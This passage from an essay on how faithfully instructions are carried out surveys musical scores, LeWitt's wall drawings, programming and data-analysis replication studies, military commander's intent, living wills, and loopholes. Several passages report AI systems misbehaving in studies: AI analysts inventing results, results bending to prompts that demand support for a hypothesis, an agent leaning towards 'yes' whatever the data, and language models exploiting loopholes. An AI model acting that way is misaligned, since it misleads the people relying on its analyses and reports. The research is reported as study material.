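4. Nothing complies with two different characters.
5. People can tell, at least in principle, which characters a sound or other event does not comply with.

Typed English meets the first two conditions, since readers can tell an "a" from a "b", but it fails the other three. For example, "bank" has two meanings, and one man can be both a doctor and an Englishman, so someone who sees him cannot work back to a single word. Goodman thought the notes in standard musical notation come close to meeting all five conditions, but words such as *allegro* do not. He therefore did not count verbal tempo marks as part of what defines a work.

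Under Goodman's theory, a dreary performance with every note correct is a performance of the work, but a brilliant one with a single wrong note is not. Musicians dislike this consequence, but Goodman defended it. Suppose that one wrong note never changes which work an orchestra is playing. Then someone could get from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to "Three Blind Mice" by changing, adding or leaving out one note at a time, and every performance along the way would be of the same work.

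The obvious reply from musicians is that nearly every live performance contains wrong notes, and people still say the orchestra played Beethoven. Goodman compared this everyday usage to calling a whale a fish, which is harmless in conversation but no use in a precise theory.

A better reply to the chain is that it depends on comparing each performance with the one before. If people instead compare every performance with the score and allow up to *k* wrong notes, no performance of the Fifth is more than *k* notes away from what Beethoven wrote, and any two differ by at most 2*k*. The chain then can't lead to "Three Blind Mice", which differs from the score by far more than the limit allows.

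Under this reply, any value of *k* is somewhat arbitrary, and if two scores are similar enough, one performance can fall within *k* notes of both, so we can no longer tell from the sounds alone which work the orchestra played. Jerrold Levinson, in *What a Musical Work Is* (1980), allowed for imperfect performances by requiring that the players intend to follow the work's instructions and largely succeed. This matches how people talk about concerts, but it makes the identity of a performance depend partly on the players' intentions, which are in neither the score nor the sound.

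In LeWitt's Wall Drawing 123, the first drafter draws a wavy vertical line, the second copies it, the third copies the second's line, and so on across the wall. Each line is close to its neighbour, but small errors can add up until the last line looks very different from the first. If everyone had copied the first line instead, nobody's mistakes would have passed to the next person.

The texts also change. Roberts found that publications had long given the width of the square in Wall Drawing 32 as 60 inches, while LeWitt's original gave 36. A conscientious drafter working from a catalogue would have drawn a square with almost three times the intended area. LeWitt also changed some wording himself. In the title of Wall Drawing 48 (1970), four drafters each earn $4.00 an hour, a figure he raised over the years to $44.00 to keep up with inflation. He evidently thought he was preserving the old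 work, though a strict reader would say that the change made a new score.

### Is a wall drawing an algorithm?

Wall Drawing 46 is not a score by Goodman's standard, because its text overlaps with that of Wall Drawing 69, which asks for lines "not long, not straight, not touching, drawn at random using four colors". Someone could arguably satisfy both texts by covering a wall evenly with short, wavy, vertical lines in four colours, placed at random. A visitor could not tell from the wall which text the drafter had followed.

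Magnus (2018), in *That Some of Sol Lewitt's Later Wall Drawings Aren't Wall Drawings*, proposes a looser standard. He thinks a wall drawing is an algorithm for making a mural, meaning a specific set of instructions for carrying out a procedure. His main example, Wall Drawing 11 (1969), divides a wall into four equal parts and puts three of the four kinds of line (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) on top of one another in each part. Anyone who follows the instructions makes Wall Drawing 11, even after the museum has painted over the previous version.

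That rule comes much closer to a notation, because a horizontal line is easy to tell from a diagonal one, but it still leaves choices open. There are four ways to pick three kinds of line out of four, so the four parts can be filled in 4⁴ = 256 ways. A drafter who knows that LeWitt liked to run through every combination will use each set of three once, which leaves 4! = 24 arrangements. The rule, as Magnus quotes it, also doesn't specify how far apart the lines should be. Even if Wall Drawing 11 is an algorithm, two people can follow it correctly and make different drawings.

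Magnus excludes two kinds of work. In *Closet Piece II*, Yoko Ono tells readers to put one memory into one half of their head and let the other half long for it. Nobody could carry that out, so he thinks it is closer to a poem than an instruction. He also excludes LeWitt's Wall Drawing 793B (1996), a work of irregular wavy bands of colour. The drafters at MASS MoCA projected LeWitt's original drawing onto the wall and traced it, as painters' assistants have done for centuries. Magnus concludes that the work is a wall drawing in name only.

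He is right that tracing differs from following a rule, but an author who mainly wants the same picture twice should probably prefer tracing. LeWitt could not have described those bands in words nearly as precisely as he drew them.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Programmers working from a specification can check their agreement much more strictly than drafters can, because a test can compare every output. In Knight and Leveson's missile-defence experiment, 23 of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9 percent of the test inputs. The 21 students who estimated their programs' reliability gave figures from 75 to 100 percent, and most of the programs did better than estimated.

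Some students read the text for an hour and others for up to 35 hours, and they spent from 4 to 50 hours on design. Their programs still gave the same answers almost every time.

The specification was only partly responsible for this. Knight and Leveson also gave each student fifteen sets of sample data with the correct outputs. Students could email questions, and when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Those tests worked rather like LeWitt's veto, since they rejected unsatisfactory results without adding to the instructions.

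Engineers were already relying on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 had two for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs gave different results. These checks protect passengers when one program is wrong or when both are wrong in different ways, but not when both are wrong in the same way, which is why the joint failures among the 27 programs mattered. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had made inaccurate statements about it.

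Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, and their results give a clearer idea of why separate programs fail together. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of the other 21, only four gave a wrong answer, while the rest crashed or produced no usable program. On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Among those that did, 81 of the 146 pairs written in different programming languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

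The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. This requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, because the third point lies inside the circle whose diameter joins the other two. The circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they do not.

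Another fault did come from the text, which leaves unclear which of two angles a program should measure at a point. In exact arithmetic, both choices give the same answer. But the specification also supplies a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, and with that function the two choices can give different answers in close cases.

Ron and colleagues write in their introduction that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. Their detailed findings fit that claim poorly, because the text is clear about the circle and the programs got it wrong anyway. A sentence warning that the two circles may differ could still have prevented the error. Extra words can help someone who understands the task but is about to make a mistake in carrying it out.

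### One question and twenty-nine analyses

A research question usually fixes much less than a program specification. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams had the same data on 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, including the number of matches and red cards for each player-referee pair. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the skin tone of 1,586 players from photographs.

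The teams reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin with the odds for players with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, or odds 31 percent higher for the darkest-skinned players. The lowest was 0.89, or 11 percent lower, and the highest was 2.93, or nearly three times as high. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. This split may exaggerate how much the teams disagreed, since two similar estimates can fall on either side of the line for significance, so the range of estimates is stronger evidence that their results differed.

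Analysts had to decide, for example, whether to adjust for a player's position or league, and how to handle referees who give out more cards than others. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of such adjustments. They commented on one another's methods after a first round and could revise their own before the final one. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences in their results, and even the analyses that other teams rated highly reached different answers. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid, even among honest experts.

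The organisers had no particular number in mind, so the study measures agreement between teams rather than fidelity to an intention. But a client who hired only one of these teams would have received one answer, perhaps a very convincing one, with no indication that another competent team would have given a different one.

The programmers and analysts had different tasks and guidance, so these results don't show that programmers agree and analysts do not. The programmers had a text that defined a correct output for every input, as well as examples, answers to their questions and a test to pass. The analysts had a one-sentence question for which nobody knew the right answer.

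### AI models as analysts

Researchers repeated this kind of study in 2026 with AI models, which can analyse the same data hundreds of times at little cost. Tiny choices can change a result. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on a single task and found that part of the variation came from how a program sorted tied records, because the order determined which record counted as the first. Few people writing instructions would think to add a rule for ties. The study also found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data, though it covered only one dataset and did not let the models run their code and correct it.

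*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the soccer study. The researchers used four AI models from 2025 to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the soccer data. Their instructions were more specific than those of Silberzahn and colleagues because they named the exact quantity to estimate. Another AI model checked each analysis and passed 3,303, or 67 percent. It rejected analyses for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity.

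The analyses that passed still disagreed. One dataset came from a long-running survey of American voters, and the question was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit more closely with the ideology they claim. The fit was closer among heavy viewers in some runs and looser in others. The runs differed in which other factors they adjusted for, which statistical method they used and whether they combined data from several elections.

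Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. In one version they described the hypothesis as probably false, and in another they told the model to find the strongest possible support for it and said they did not care how. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second version, depending on the dataset. It changed much less when they only described the hypothesis as likely or unlikely. The runs told to find support were following their instructions, but a reader who sees only the finished report would not know about the request, so the researchers want people to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

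AI analyses can also agree for a bad reason. A model may tend to answer "yes" whatever the data contain, in which case agreement among a hundred runs is little evidence about the world. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, devised a test for this. They asked an AI agent a yes-or-no question about each of eleven datasets, to be answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data in which they had shuffled every column to remove any real relationship. In both sets of runs they also made small changes that should not matter to a good analyst, such as renaming columns or adding a sentence expressing a belief about the answer.

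They then measured how much the two sets of answers overlapped:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*,

where *f* is the distribution of answers on the real data and *g* the distribution on the shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the two have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The soccer data passed, with answers that were consistently on the "yes" side and clearly different from those on shuffled data. A dataset on schools did not. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly on the "yes" side, but the overlap was 0.28, above the limit of 0.2 that the researchers had set. All these runs used one model, so even on the soccer data some of the agreement may reflect that model's habits.

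Bertran and colleagues also tested whether a more detailed text makes the answers more similar. They gave the AI models the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and allowed them to depart from it for good reason. The new estimates clustered around that team's original figure, and the choices the team had not written down did not change the conclusion. This is the most direct evidence here that a more detailed specification can produce agreement, although it comes from one team's method on a well-known dataset whose published results may have been in the models' training data. Analysts following an equally careful account of another of the 29 teams' methods might have agreed just as closely on a different number.

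## How often do people carry out written instructions as the author wanted?

To measure how faithfully instructions are carried out, researchers need an author who had a definite intention and can tell them what it was. Army commanders and patients have such intentions, unlike the organisers of the soccer study, and researchers have compared these intentions with what other people decided on their behalf. Most of these studies used situations where problems were likely, so their figures don't show how often people carry out instructions in general as the author wanted.

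### Sixteen company commanders

A US Army order includes a statement of the commander's intent, which briefly explains what the operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends. Subordinates need it because battles depart from plans and there may be no time to ask for new orders. The Army added the idea to its main field manual in 1982, borrowing from the German army's practice of giving subordinates an aim and trusting them to choose the method. From the Green Notebook's *Commanders As Communicators* (2017) quotes a later manual's definition: the intent "succinctly describes what constitutes success for the operation."

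Commanders often use the statement of intent for something else. Dotterer complains in *Commander's Intent* that company commanders give lengthy guidance under that heading and blur the line between the intent and the plan. One brigade commander on an exercise in California wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked what his own mission was, the brigade commander answered that another unit would not get through unless the battalion did its part. An officer who knows this can look for another way to let the other unit through if his route is blocked, whereas the written statement would leave him with only a task he could no longer carry out.

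In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck tested how well intent reaches the people who must act on it. He studied four battalions, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs, and briefed them back to the battalion commander. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

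An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the enemy or the terrain kept a company from completing its mission, though it could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted overall. In the second, the company had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander explained how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders responded separately, and the battalion commander judged whether their responses matched what he expected.

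The battalion commander accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53 percent. Shattuck discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but he accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines." That leaves 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

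Both figures are defensible because they measure different things. A lucky match is still what the author wanted, so it counts towards fidelity, though an officer who misreads one report may not be lucky with the next. The three lenient matches count if the standard is the author's verdict on seeing the result, but not if it is what he had in mind beforehand. Removing only those three leaves 14 of 32, or 44 percent. The 34 percent figure is closest to how often the officers understood what their commander wanted and acted on it.

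Company commanders who matched the intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally didn't mention the statement of intent. Some made tactical mistakes, such as moving a company without enough time to finish before the enemy attacked its flank. Others waited for more information, or kept to their assigned mission after an event nearby had put the battalion's aim at risk. A few disagreed with their commander about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay". Only the disagreements over terms are plainly misreadings of the text, because an officer with a poor grasp of tactics may know exactly what his commander wants and still choose a bad way to get it.

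The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer did better. But with sixteen officers, he could have missed quite a large effect. The small sample also makes the main figures very uncertain. Treating the 32 responses as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 69 percent for the higher figure and about 20 to 52 percent for the lower one. The real uncertainty is greater because the responses were not independent, as each officer gave two and each battalion commander judged eight.

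Every officer also had a statement of intent, so the experiment cannot show how much the statements helped. Shattuck thought that all the statements contained enough information for a good response. If he was wrong, some of the failures were the authors' fault rather than the readers'. The reports described only surprises, so the officers might have scored much higher when the plan worked.

### Living wills

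A living will states what medical treatment a person would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. Once that happens, the person cannot tell a researcher what they would have wanted, as a battalion commander can. Whoever then decides for the patient, usually a spouse or child, is called a surrogate.

Researchers test surrogates by asking them and their patients about imaginary cases while the patients are well enough to answer, because an unconscious patient cannot say whether a surrogate chose correctly. In one case, the patient has had a major stroke and is in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine. The patient chooses among treatments, and the surrogate independently predicts the choice. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered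 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 percent of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be correct 50 percent of the time.

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether a written directive improves on this. They studied 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses or children, and randomly assigned each pair to one of five groups. In one group, the surrogate predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses without any document. In the other four, the surrogate first read a directive that the patient had completed. These four groups differed in whether the directive covered particular medical scenarios or the patient's general values, and in whether the pair discussed it.

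None of the four versions made surrogates significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment. But when the patient had never written a directive before the study, surrogates who discussed one with the patient thought they understood the patient better and felt more comfortable.

The documents may still have contained useful information. *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider's (2004) critique of living wills, cites a study in which emergency-room doctors who had never met the patients predicted their wishes more accurately with a living will than without one. A living will may tell a stranger things that a spouse already knows. This explanation fits less well with another study the paper cites, in which patients' own primary care doctors gained nothing from reading the directives. Those doctors presumably knew the patients better than an emergency doctor would, but not nearly as well as a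 spouse.

Later trials have mostly tested a conversation in addition to the written form. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* compared 58 pairs of patients and caregivers in a Portuguese palliative care service. Some pairs had an open discussion of the patient's directive with a doctor, while for the others the doctor only assessed the patient's condition. A month later, agreement had improved on 8 of 12 questions in the discussion group and on 3 of 12 in the other, but the differences were not statistically significant. A trial this small could easily miss a real benefit. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes an earlier trial with 60 pairs, in which discussing the patient's values made no significant difference in 27 of 30 situations. Some trials of a longer, structured interview led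 by a trained facilitator did find that surrogates understood patients better afterwards, while the form on its own has the weakest record of these approaches.

### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider argued that the United States should stop encouraging everyone to write a living will. They identified five conditions that must all hold for the policy to work, and thought none of them did.

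1. People must have living wills. When Fagerlin and Schneider wrote, about 18 percent of Americans did.
2. They must decide what they would want. Many know little about the treatments, and their choices depend on the wording. In one study of 201 elderly people, 12 percent chose a treatment described negatively and 30 percent chose it when the description was positive.
3. They must put it into words. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the most common answer was, in full, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."
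4. The document must reach the people making the decision. Researchers checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will and found the form in only 16 percent of them.
5. Those people must understand the document and follow it. In one study, a quarter of patients received care that was inconsistent with their living wills.

For illustration, if each of the five conditions held independently with a probability of 80 percent, which is higher than several of the figures above, all five would hold only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An author who worries only about the wording therefore addresses a small part of the problem.

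In practice, people mostly blame vague wording, and Fagerlin and Schneider describe attempts to fix it. Early living wills were so general that they gave doctors little guidance. Advocates then wrote detailed questionnaires, but these asked about more situations than patients could understand. The "values history" came next, in which patients describe their general beliefs so that others can infer what they would want. Fagerlin and Schneider thought this brought back the vagueness of the early living wills.

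Even when an instruction is clear, a doctor must decide when it applies. Many living wills take effect once the patient is dying, but for patients with heart failure, the median estimate of their chance of living six more months is still 50 percent on the day before death. By the time everyone agrees that a patient is dying, further treatment often looks pointless with or without a living will.

The best evidence against Fagerlin and Schneider comes from studies of patients who died. In 2010 Silveira, Kim and Langa reported on Americans who had died aged 60 or over, using interviews with people who had known them. Among those who had left a living will and had lost the ability to make decisions, 83 percent of those who had asked for limited care received it, and 97 percent of those who had asked for comfort care received that. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that living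 wills make no difference. But they may overstate the effect of living wills, because dying patients often receive limited or comfort care anyway, and the researchers relied on what the people interviewed remembered.

A randomised trial by Detering and colleagues, also from 2010, avoids part of that problem. Hospital patients in Melbourne aged 80 or over either received ordinary care or discussed their wishes with a trained facilitator, with their families present if possible. Among those who died within six months, doctors and relatives knew and followed the wishes of 25 out of 29 patients in the facilitated group and 8 out of 27 in the ordinary-care group. This measure combines knowing the wishes with following them, so a patient whose wishes nobody knew counts as a failure even if the care matched those wishes. The trial supports a programme of conversations that also produces documents,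 but it provides little evidence about forms that people fill in alone and don't share.

Fagerlin and Schneider recommended that patients appoint a surrogate through a durable power of attorney, since a surrogate knows more at the time of the decision than a patient can know years before. This knowledge doesn't make surrogates better at guessing the patient's wishes, but many patients care more about who decides. In two large studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71 and 78 percent of patients preferred to leave the final decision on resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated preferences followed. For these patients, a relative who departs from the written wishes in good faith may be doing what they wanted.

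### When the author's wishes change

A surrogate may read a living will correctly and still choose a treatment that the patient no longer wants. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an analysis of eleven studies in which patients stated their wishes about life-sustaining treatment more than once. On average, 71 percent of the wishes stayed the same (range 57 to 89 percent). So even a living will that was accurate when written and is read correctly could be wrong almost three times in ten about what the patient would say now.

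Most experiments on surrogates leave this loss out, because the patient and the surrogate answer at about the same time. The two losses can combine. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the surrogate correctly predicts the patient's original answer 70 percent of the time, and the patient's answer stays the same 71 percent of the time, independently of whether the surrogate was right. The surrogate's choice then matches the patient's later wish in

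0.70 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.29 = 0.58

of cases, or 58 percent. The second term covers cases in which the surrogate guessed wrong and the patient then came round to the surrogate's answer. Real errors are probably not independent, since a wish that the patient holds weakly may be both harder to predict and likelier to change.

Some apparent changes of mind are also just inconsistent answers. People asked the same difficult question twice may answer differently even though nothing has changed. So if patients contradict themselves a quarter of the time, a surrogate whose answer differs from one of theirs has not necessarily misunderstood them.

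Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed newer evidence from 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. This looks worse for living wills than the older average, but Murali and colleagues used a stricter measure. They counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any time, and used the highest figure when a study gave several.

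Under this measure, more patients count as unstable when they are interviewed more often, even if they are no more changeable. If each patient has a 15 percent chance of giving a new answer at each interview after the first, 15 percent will change over two interviews, and 1 − 0.85⁶ = 62 percent will change at least once over seven. The studies in the review assessed patients between two and seven times. Among the better studies, each additional assessment was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing. The measure also counts a patient as unstable if she changes her mind and then changes it back, although her living will matches her wishes again.

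People's wishes can change and then change back. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study in which patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in hospital and returned almost to its original level within three to six months. In a small study of childbirth, eighteen women's wishes about pain relief were fairly steady before labour. During active labour they shifted towards avoiding pain, and after the birth they shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia. It's not obvious which of these wishes an executor should follow. A woman who wrote that she wanted no anaesthetic may have meant the instruction to override anything she said in labour, or she may not have known how much labour would hurt.

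Murali and colleagues found that changes were associated with patients' health, their emotional state and how well they understood their prognosis. They concluded that care planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance. This is good advice for patients who can still be consulted or have a trusted relative, but it is less useful for those who can't be consulted and have no such relative, because an old document may be the only evidence of what they wanted.

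Surrogates may also understand a current wish and decide against it. CU Anschutz's *How do surrogates make treatment decisions for patients with dementia* describes a survey in which people read about imaginary hospital patients with written directives. They were more likely to recommend comfort care for patients with dementia and leaned towards life-extending treatment for patients without it, even when the directive asked for the opposite. A study that only counts mismatches would not distinguish these decisions from misreadings.

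### Why authors do not expect to be misunderstood

People who give and receive instructions usually think the instructions were understood better than they were. Yale Daily News' *Surrogates overly confident of patients treatment preferences* (2018) reports a study in which 75 percent of surrogates were extremely confident that they knew the patient's views well enough to decide for them. Only 21 percent correctly gave the patient's ratings of all the health states in the study. Nothing suggests that three-quarters of the surrogates had grounds for extreme confidence, although the test was demanding and a surrogate could fail it and still make the right decision.

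Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford demonstrated the same error in authors. She asked people to choose a familiar song from a list of 25 and tap its rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but the listeners named three out of 120. A tapper hears the melody in their head while tapping and finds it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks. Tapping is a terrible way to convey a melody, so we can learn little about written instructions from the size of the gap.

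In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had forty speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud and try to convey one meaning of each. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous. Listeners misunderstood 39 percent of them and were just as confident when wrong as when right.

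Figures in Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* imply that speakers overestimated how often they were understood. Listeners understood them 61 percent of the time and misunderstood them 39 percent of the time. When listeners misunderstood, speakers thought they had succeeded 46 percent of the time. When listeners understood, speakers thought they had failed 12 percent of the time. Speakers therefore expected to be understood in 0.46 × 39 + 0.88 × 61 = 72 percent of cases. (Schonwlad describes the 46 percent as the share of supposed successes that were really failures, but that is inconsistent with the other figures.)

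In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and colleagues had students send one another sarcastic and serious statements, either in writing or by voice, and the recipients had to tell which were sarcastic. Senders expected recipients to be right 78 percent of the time in both cases. Recipients were right 73 percent of the time when they heard the statement, but only 56 percent when they read it, which is little better than guessing. Recipients also overestimated how well they had understood.

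Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a more recent experiment in which Chinese speakers tried to convey one of several possible meanings of a phrase. Listeners understood 44 percent of the time, but the speakers thought the rate was 70 percent and the listeners thought it was 85 percent.

| What people tried to convey | Success they expected | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Songs, by tapping | 50% | 2.5% |
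| Ambiguous English sentences, spoken | 72% | 61% |
| Sarcasm or seriousness, by email | 78% | 56% |
| Ambiguous Chinese phrases, spoken | 70% | 44% |

The researchers deliberately chose messages that were easy to misunderstand, so the rates in the last column do not apply to ordinary speech or writing. The direction of the error is more informative, because in all four experiments people expected to be understood more often than they were.

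The usual explanation for why people overestimate how well they are understood is that they cannot set aside what they know. Someone who means "the man who had the gun" finds that reading natural and forgets that the words also allow another. Keysar and Henly's second experiment suggests that this is only part of the cause. The researchers played recordings of the conversations to people who had not taken part but knew what each speaker had meant. These observers did not systematically overestimate how well the listeners had understood. Keysar thinks that the mental effort of speaking makes it harder for speakers to notice that they might be misunderstood. If the same is true of writing, a colleague who knows what the author wants could judge the draft better than the author can.

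Familiarity can make overconfidence worse. In other experiments, people overestimated how well they had conveyed a meaning, and did so more with friends than with strangers. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found a similar effect between languages. Italian listeners overestimated how well they understood a speaker's meaning more in Spanish than in a Chinese dialect, while native Mandarin speakers made the larger error with the Chinese dialect. Listeners were more confident when the language was close to their own, which accounted for at least some of the difference.

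Doctors also overestimate how well they communicate at work. One group of hospital interns thought their end-of-shift patient handovers had gone well, but for 60 percent of the patients, the intern taking over failed to identify what the departing intern thought was most important.

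## When do executors knowingly depart from what the author wanted?

The officers, surrogates and interns in these studies were mostly trying to do what someone else wanted, but other executors understand what the author wants and deliberately depart from it.

A servant told to "fetch some soupmeat" might bring back a single cube of beef because he doesn't feel like carrying a heavy parcel. He knows the housekeeper meant enough for the family's soup, but one cube is arguably "some", so he can claim to have obeyed. He is exploiting a loophole to avoid the work without an open quarrel, though she may not believe him.

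Now suppose the servants are in a dispute over wages and have agreed to work to rule, doing exactly what their orders require and nothing more. The servant buys the right amount of meat from the right butcher. He can smell that it is going off, but he buys it anyway because nobody told him to check. He reads the order in the normal way but withholds the judgement the housekeeper was counting on. He wants her to notice, because the protest won't work otherwise. She may dismiss him, but she will have trouble naming an order he broke.

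Or the housekeeper tells him to slip the meat under his coat while the butcher isn't looking. He understands her but refuses because it would be theft. He may lose his job too, and he can't calm her down by claiming he tried to obey.

### Why a loophole requires understanding

*Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) gives the example of a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The girl piles her toys on the bed, where she can go on playing with them. To exploit this loophole, she has to work out what her mother wants, notice that it conflicts with what she wants herself, and find another reading that fits the words and suits her better. She also has to weigh the effort of tidying up against the consequences of saying no. A child who thought her mother cared only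 about the floor might have made the same pile, but she would not have been exploiting a loophole.

By this definition, a machine that scores well in a way its designers did not intend has not necessarily exploited a loophole, because it may only be maximising the objective they gave it. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) likens calling such a machine a cheat to calling a collapsed bridge lazy.

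Bridgers and her co-authors asked 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents reported that 60 percent of the children used loopholes or had done so, and that while the habit lasted, these children did so every few days to every few weeks. One child, told to do some reading, read a sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", started jumping on the other one. On average, parents put the start of the habit at 5.6 years, its peak at 7.4 and its end at 9.3. These ages depend on what parents noticed and remembered, and a parent can mistake an honest misunderstanding for a loophole.

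### When people choose a loophole over refusing

People seem to use loopholes mainly because doing so gets them into less trouble than refusing would. Bridgers and her co-authors had 55 adults read stories in which a child obeyed a parent, disobeyed or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than open disobedience. They also expected the parent to find it funnier.

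But using a loophole doesn't save much trouble compared with refusing. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, gave 360 adults stories about other adults and had them rate the consequences from 0 to 10. In one story, a man's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces his basketball in the living room. In everyday stories like this, participants expected a loophole to cause 1.1 points less trouble than refusing but 4.3 points more than complying. By their ratings, a loophole avoids only about a fifth of the extra trouble that refusing would bring (1.1 / 5.4).

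In stories involving a moral wrong, that advantage largely disappeared. In one, a man takes a package from his neighbour's porch. When a friend tells him to put it back, he does, but takes a different package. Participants expected such loopholes to cause about as much trouble as refusing, and did not find them funny. Parece and her co-authors suspected that people might think these loopholes worse than refusal because they treat a serious matter as a joke. But the results did not support this when another 150 people compared the two responses directly.

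People's choices also depend on who is giving the instruction. Murthy and her co-authors cite earlier findings that people are more likely to choose a loophole over open defiance when refusing would have serious consequences for them, as with a boss or a parent. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) suggests instead that a person may simply obey a boss, ignore a subordinate and use loopholes with equals. The two accounts are compatible if people rarely depart from a boss's wishes, but usually use a loophole when they do.

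### The age at which children use loopholes

*Learning Loopholes* later followed the parent survey with three studies of children, for 733 participants in all. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, 108 children aged four to nine judged how much trouble a child in a story would get into. The four-year-olds expected a loophole to cause as much trouble as ignoring the parent, while children from five to eight expected it to cause less. An earlier pilot found a difference even in its younger half, aged four to six, but it included only 20 children in total, so the larger study is better evidence.

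In another of these studies, children aged five to nine had to invent loopholes for a character in a story. They got better at this between five and seven, and could do it reliably by eight. (The study included 140 children according to Scientific American, but fifty according to BOLD, a website about research on child development.) Children also expected others to use loopholes more when their goals conflicted with their parents'. At about the same ages, children get better at understanding irony and metaphor and working out what other people believe. This fits the idea that using loopholes requires understanding, although the studies do not show that one ability causes the other.

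Tomer Ullman, a co-author of this research, suggests that parents add "and no funny business!" to their requests. The phrase doesn't rule out any particular reading, so it can't help a child who is honestly confused. If it works, it does so because the child learns that the parent won't accept confusion as an excuse. Lieber thought that an author must eventually rely on the executor's good faith, and a parent who adds this phrase is asking for it.

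### Working to rule

Bridgers and her co-authors note that workers and soldiers have long pretended to misunderstand orders they hated but did not dare to disobey. Workers who openly work to rule have less need to pretend. In 1972, British railway unions told their members to follow the employer's rule book strictly, which disrupted the trains. The unions argued that workers could not break their contracts by obeying their employer's own rules.

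The Court of Appeal disagreed. One of the judges, Lord Denning, imagined a man hired to drive a passenger to the station. The passenger doesn't tell him to hurry, because there is plenty of time, and the driver goes slowly to make the passenger miss the train. He has done what the words of the contract required, but Denning thought he had plainly broken it. On this view, whether a slow journey is a breach depends on why the driver was slow.

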